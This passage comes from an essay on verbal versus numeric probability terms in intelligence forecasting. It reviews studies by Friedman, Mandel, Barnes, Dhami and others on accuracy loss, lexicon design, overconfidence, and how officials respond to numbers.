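The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the error that remains when the reader receives exactly *p*, and replacing *p* with *q* adds (*p* − *q*)². If an analyst estimates 57% and writes "likely", a reader who assumes the middle of the US range will read it as 67.5%. This adds 0.105², or about 0.011, to the unavoidable error of 0.245.

The next table gives the average increase in error when Friedman and colleagues sorted the real forecasts into categories. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers each year.

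| Forecasters | US lexicon | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The best forecasters lose the most accuracy, especially on forecasts near 0% and 100%, where they have little error to begin with. A calibrated forecast of 1% has an unavoidable error of only 0.0099. With seven equal categories, the lowest runs from 0% to about 14%, and moving the forecast to its midpoint of 7% increases that error by more than a third. Moving it to 3%, the midpoint of the lowest US category, increases the error by only 4%. The narrow categories at the ends of the US list are therefore a good design choice. But they do not resolve Mandel's objection about rare disasters,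 because the Brier score hardly distinguishes a probability of 1% from one in a million.

Sorting can even help overconfident forecasters by moving their estimates away from the extremes. With seven equal categories, the median score for the most extreme forecasts improved slightly across all forecasters, although the average score got worse.

Most forecasters, then, would lose very little accuracy by using the US categories. They would lose much more by using cruder practices that remain common in official reports. Friedman and colleagues point to the 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the previous year's election, which printed the lexicon but used none of its terms in its key judgments. It instead used phrases such as "we assess" and levels of confidence, which they treat as dividing the probability scale into two and three categories respectively. An agency that reports this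 way would gain most of the available accuracy just by using its lexicon.

This calculation favors words, because it assumes that every reader takes a term to mean the midpoint of its range, when readers often interpret terms differently from the lexicon. It also covers mostly short-term forecasts, made an average of 76 days before the question closed. The forecasters were volunteers who had stated their estimates as numbers.

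Researchers must assign a number to a verbal forecast before they can score it. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports. They had five experienced intelligence analysts read the reports and estimate the probability that each forecast implied for a specific event. At least two analysts gave estimates for 83 of the forecasts, and on 22 of these their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more.

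Probability words were only part of the difficulty. Readers had to work out the chance of a clash with at least 100 deaths from reports written in the style of this invented example: one group "might seek to confront" a rival militia.

Stastny and Lehner compared the resulting numbers with a prediction market, in which intelligence analysts traded points on the outcomes of events and the price served as a collective forecast. The market was off by 30 percentage points on average and the reports by 42. Mandel's commentary *Too soon to tell* (2019) objected that the reports' error partly reflected the readers' own views. The readers had made their own forecasts before reading each report, and these correlated at 0.52 with the numbers they then assigned to it. Their own forecasts were also about as accurate as the market's, with a Brier score of 0.194 against 0.188, while the numbers they assigned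 to the reports scored a worse 0.252.

The correlation does not prove that the readers' own views influenced how they read the reports, because a well-informed reader and a well-informed report should often agree. Stastny and Lehner largely avoided this problem by comparing each reader with the average reading of the same report. A reader's own forecast and reading fell on the same side of that average in 61% of cases, where 50% would indicate no influence. They call this a small effect, but it supports Mandel's view that the reports' score depended partly on who read them.

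Mandel proposes a trial in which some analysts answer a set of questions with the seven US terms and others answer with numbers. Researchers would still have to convert the terms to numbers, either by taking the midpoint of each range or by asking analysts or readers what number each term means to them.

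## Should agencies use numbers instead, as Mandel argues?

Mandel recommends that agencies give numeric probabilities wherever feasible in estimates that support important decisions, and that analysts keep these forecasts separate from any advice. An analyst who cannot defend "70%" could instead write "60% to 80%", choosing the range for that event rather than taking it from a lexicon.

Mandel's position has changed. In 2015, *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* still recommended lexicons, provided that organizations built them from people's actual interpretations of the words. In 2021, Dhami and Mandel argued against relying on lexicons at all. They accept that numbers are harder to get from analysts and that readers with poor numeracy may misunderstand them. But they argue that training and practice can reduce these problems, while the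 faults of verbal probabilities are inherent and no lexicon would remove them.

Mandel's argument is clearly right for some of the lexicons' faults. Giving the words new numerical ranges would not stop "unlikely" from sounding like advice against acting, or help a reader multiply the chances of four "likely" conditions. But lexicons exist mainly to prevent misunderstanding, and the 2015 results on that point looked encouraging.

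### Lexicons built from people's interpretations

Ho, Budescu, Dhami and Mandel asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well each of eleven probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, could replace phrases such as "very likely". The analysts rated each fit from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("absolutely"). Plotting the average ratings for a phrase gives a curve, known as a membership function, that peaks at the best-fitting probability. The researchers set the boundary between two neighboring phrases where their curves cross, which is where both phrases fit equally well. They also tried a simpler method that used only each person's best-fitting probability for a phrase.

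They then checked how often the numbers 27 British analysts gave for the phrases fell within each list's ranges. The rate was 79% for the new lexicon, 58% for the one from the simpler method, 56% for UK Defence Intelligence's list and 53% for the US list. For most phrases, though, the British analysts' interpretations fitted the US ranges better than the UK ones.

A parallel study used the IPCC's climate statements. Ranges built from American readers' answers contained 50% of British and 45% of Australian best estimates. The IPCC's own ranges contained 27% and 25%, even though the readers could see the IPCC's table. Part of this gain came from making the terms vaguer, since a wider range contains more estimates. "Very likely", for example, changed from "more than 90%" to "75–100%".

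The new list's advantage over the US intelligence list also depended heavily on the US list's two end terms, "remote chance" and "almost certainly". Without them, the US list did about as well as the new one. As with Dhami's circles, the test may have been unfair to those terms, because analysts rated only multiples of ten and the US ranges for those terms contain none.

More seriously, the analysts hardly distinguished some of the phrases. The Canadians' best-fitting probability averaged 83% for "very likely" and 84% for "almost certainly". They put "remote chance" at 23%, slightly above "very unlikely" at 19%, and individual answers for "remote chance" had a standard deviation of 31 points. Changing the boundaries of the ranges cannot make people distinguish phrases they treat as synonyms. The study also measured how well the ranges fitted people's existing habits, but nobody tested whether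 the new lexicon helped readers understand reports better.

### Numbers in a Canadian intelligence unit

Critics of Mandel's proposal often object that analysts cannot judge world events precisely enough to use numbers. The most direct evidence on this comes from Alan Barnes, who directed a division of analysts covering the Middle East and Africa in Canada's Privy Council Office. He gave them a list that assigned one number to each term, such as 10% for "very unlikely" and 90% for "almost certain", and the division recorded these numbers.

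Canadian analysts were reluctant to use numbers, according to Dhami's summary of Barnes's account. They found it hard to calculate a probability for the kind of event they were forecasting and thought a figure would look more precise than it was. They also worried, with good reason, that others would use the numbers to evaluate their performance, since Barnes was already checking the forecasts against what happened.

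Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of the division's forecasts from 2005 to 2011. In 94% of them, the probability was above 50% for an event that happened or no higher than 50% for one that did not. The average Brier score was 0.074. A forecaster who always gave the events' overall frequency as the probability would have done worse, scoring 0.240.

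The analysts were also underconfident, meaning that their probabilities were closer to 50% than their accuracy warranted. Mandel and Barnes showed that an agency could correct this by making the forecasts more extreme, such as by changing 75% to 90% and 25% to 10%. The correction reduced the typical gap between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. However, they chose the correction using the same forecasts they tested it on. It also turns 90% into 100%, so an agency that used it would tell readers that some uncertain events were sure to happen.

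These results show that specialists can attach meaningful numbers to political forecasts, but not how difficult the forecasts were. One example gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months, and predictions that things will stay as they are tend to be right. In Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, Mandel warned against quick comparisons with the much weaker record of political experts in earlier research.

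The unit is also only a partial example of Mandel's proposal, because its analysts used a nine-step scale and its reports to readers left the numbers out. In effect, Barnes used a lexicon and kept a record of the numbers behind the words. Mandel and Barnes (2017) extended the research in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, where they translated 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words into numbers and scored them. These forecasts were also well calibrated but underconfident, so the accuracy did not depend on showing numbers to readers.

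The numbers made it possible to measure how accurate the forecasts were. In *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out that most intelligence organizations do not track their accuracy and so do not know which biases their analysts have. An agency could start by keeping a private record like Barnes's, without changing what ministers read.

The record also gives some idea of what "wherever feasible" excludes. About 16% of the unit's forecasts had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might". About 20% of the numeric forecasts described the event too loosely for anyone to say clearly whether it had happened. A 70% chance of "instability" is hardly more useful than "likely instability", so analysts would have to define events more precisely as well as add numbers. To test how much these exclusions mattered, Mandel and Barnes counted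 every "could" and "might" as 50%, which raised the average Brier score only to 0.097.

### Whether decision-makers want numbers

Officials have asked for numbers before. In June 1973 Andrew Marshall, who headed a US National Security Council committee on intelligence, wrote to the heads of the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that current methods of conveying uncertainty were unsatisfactory. According to the CIA, the DIA experimented with numeric probabilities in 1976 partly because readers complained that analysts failed to quantify uncertainty. In *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Brown and Shuford (1973) had already said that people would need motivation and training to express their uncertainty in numbers.

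In January 2015, however, the DIA told analysts that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages in its products". Its guidance instead offered a scale with 34 verbal terms, some as weak as "may" and "perhaps". The UK government likewise kept its yardstick when it explained its method in 2025.

Neither Marshall's memo nor the surveys in which members of the public preferred percentages prove that most senior officials want them. But the DIA's rule prevented analysts from giving a number even to a reader who wanted one. An agency could let readers choose between words and numbers, especially if its analysts already recorded a probability for each judgment.

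### False precision and risk-taking

Critics also fear that a number will make a guess look scientific. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, warned that numbers convey "a degree of precision that does not exist", and a US National Intelligence Estimate in 2007 gave a similar reason for avoiding them. If the critics are right, officials who see numbers will tend to be too ready to act and too slow to ask for more information.

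*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested these predictions with 407 national security officials, mostly American military officers, and about 3,000 members of the public. In one experiment, participants read proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and military aid. Some read the probabilities in words and others read them as percentages. They then rated their support for acting, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

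| Participants | Proposals | Change in support for acting with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All three | −0.10 (not significant) |
| 199 officials | Hostage rescue only | −0.81 |
| 1,458 members of the public | All three | −0.45 |

Numbers did not make any of these groups more willing to act overall. Among the 199 officials, support for waiting rose from 3.14 with words to 4.11 with numbers. Promising plans did not look better with numbers either, though they should have if people gave numbers extra weight.

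It is less clear that numbers made people more careful, because the verbal and numerical versions may not have described the same odds. In the main hostage scenario, the chance that the hostages were at the site was given as "likely" or 65%, and the chance that soldiers could rescue them if so was given as "very likely" or 80%. Multiplying the percentages gives a 52% chance of success. But the Canadian and British analysts in the 2015 study took "likely" to mean about 69% and 74%, and "very likely" to mean about 83%, which gives a 57% to 62% chance. People may have supported the plan less in the numerical version partly because it implied a lower chance of success. The critics' prediction still failed, but the result is weak evidence that numbers improve judgment. Friedman and colleagues also note that caution is not always right, since officials should sometimes act on incomplete information.

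How numbers affect officials' trust in a forecast may depend on how analysts present it. Every version of the hostage scenario included a warning that the judgments were subjective and rested on incomplete information. An official who sees only "65%" in a short briefing might treat the forecast differently. Mandel's proposal allows such warnings, and also ranges, which show that the analyst does not claim to know the exact figure.

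### Overconfident numbers

The second experiment by Friedman and colleagues produced better evidence for the critics. Participants estimated the probability that each of 35 statements was true, including one that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some gave percentages and others chose from seven verbal terms. Among officials, those who used percentages had Brier scores that were 14% worse on average than those who used verbal terms.

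The main reason was overconfidence. Officials' estimates averaged 26 percentage points away from 50% when they used numbers and 19 points when they used words. An analyst who is nearly sure may start from 100% and come down only to 95%, while "very likely" covers probabilities as low as 80%.

The size of this disadvantage depends on how the researchers converted words into numbers. With a different set of equivalents, taken from earlier research on what people mean by each term, the gap among officials fell to 6%. To compare the two formats fairly, Friedman and colleagues also rounded the percentages to the same seven values they assigned to the words. This removed any benefit from finer distinctions, one of the main arguments for numbers. Among participants who scored better than the median, the two formats did not differ significantly.

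In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) examined overconfidence on a larger scale, collecting more than 60,000 estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have received for answering 50% to every question.

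A reader who receives "90%" from such an official knows exactly what the official thinks but is still badly misinformed. Words did not solve this problem, since statements that officials called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Using words may lead some people to give more moderate estimates, but it does not make them well calibrated.

Friedman also gave a random group of officials a short text before the survey, explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident and would have done better with less extreme answers. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the officials who did not read it. This is a useful gain from about two minutes of reading, but the group still did worse than someone who always answered 50%. The officials took the survey straight after reading the text, so the study does not show how long the improvement lasted. Longer training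 may do more. Friedman cites a study in which Megan Kelly and Mandel improved intelligence analysts' accuracy with six instructional videos.

Friedman's and Barnes's studies involved very different tasks, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the underconfidence in Barnes's unit. Friedman's officials gave quick answers to 30 or 40 questions on subjects from defense spending to terrorism. Barnes's analysts wrote about regions they followed for a living and knew that their director was checking the results. Their work is closer to what Mandel wants agencies to publish, though it comes from a single division. An agency that adopted numbers would need to measure its own analysts' calibration, because a correction for overconfidence would make underconfident forecasts worse.

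### Compromises

An agency could keep the words and add numbers, since the combined format produced about as much agreement as numbers alone. The 2015 paper suggested adjusting the range to the event, which would also keep readers from mistaking the lexicon's range for the analyst's own estimate. If "very likely" generally means more than 85%, an analyst with good evidence could write "very likely (90% to 95%)". The word would still imply advice, but an agency that will not give up its lexicon could easily adopt this format.

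Agencies could also avoid both words and numbers. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) showed charts to 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets. Lines on the charts linked twelve people to an insurgent group, and varied in darkness, in thickness or in the probability term written on them. Participants estimated how likely each person was to be a member.

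Dhami and colleagues measured how closely the estimates followed the intended probabilities, with 1 as a perfect score. Words scored 0.80, darkness 0.77 and thickness 0.72. Only the difference between words and thickness was significant. When the same item appeared twice, participants gave the same estimate 84% of the time for words, 63% for darkness and 54% for thickness.

This was a hard test for the visual displays because nobody told participants whether a darker or thicker line meant a higher probability. About a fifth of them read the darkness scale backwards. A key would fix that, but readers would then have to rely on it, as they now rely on a lexicon. The words did poorly too. The median reading of "remote chance" was 30%, while the British yardstick puts it at no more than about 5%. Dhami and colleagues did not test numbers, so we can't tell from their study whether a display would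 be better than a percentage. They chose displays partly because agencies have been so unwilling to use numbers.

A former US analyst wants to simplify the lexicon instead. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, published in The Cipher Brief, proposes replacing the seven US categories with four. The analyst has written and edited thousands of assessments and says that only a tiny percentage used the official framework. Colleagues mostly wrote "likely" or "unlikely", and sometimes argued over whether an event was "likely" or "very likely" when the distinction didn't matter to the reader.

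If that experience is typical, analysts don't use much of the precision in the US lexicon, and a shorter list that they actually used might be an improvement. But the analyst is wrong that the present list requires people to judge probabilities in steps of five points. Its boundaries fall on multiples of five, but "unlikely" and "likely" each cover 25 points.

The new terms would also cause problems. "Possible" would mean 30% to 50%, although British analysts in Dhami's study used it much more broadly. The analyst also seems to rank "likely" above "probable", although the current US list gives them the same meaning. And "unlikely" would cover everything below 30%, so it would describe both an attack with a 1% chance and one with a 29% chance.
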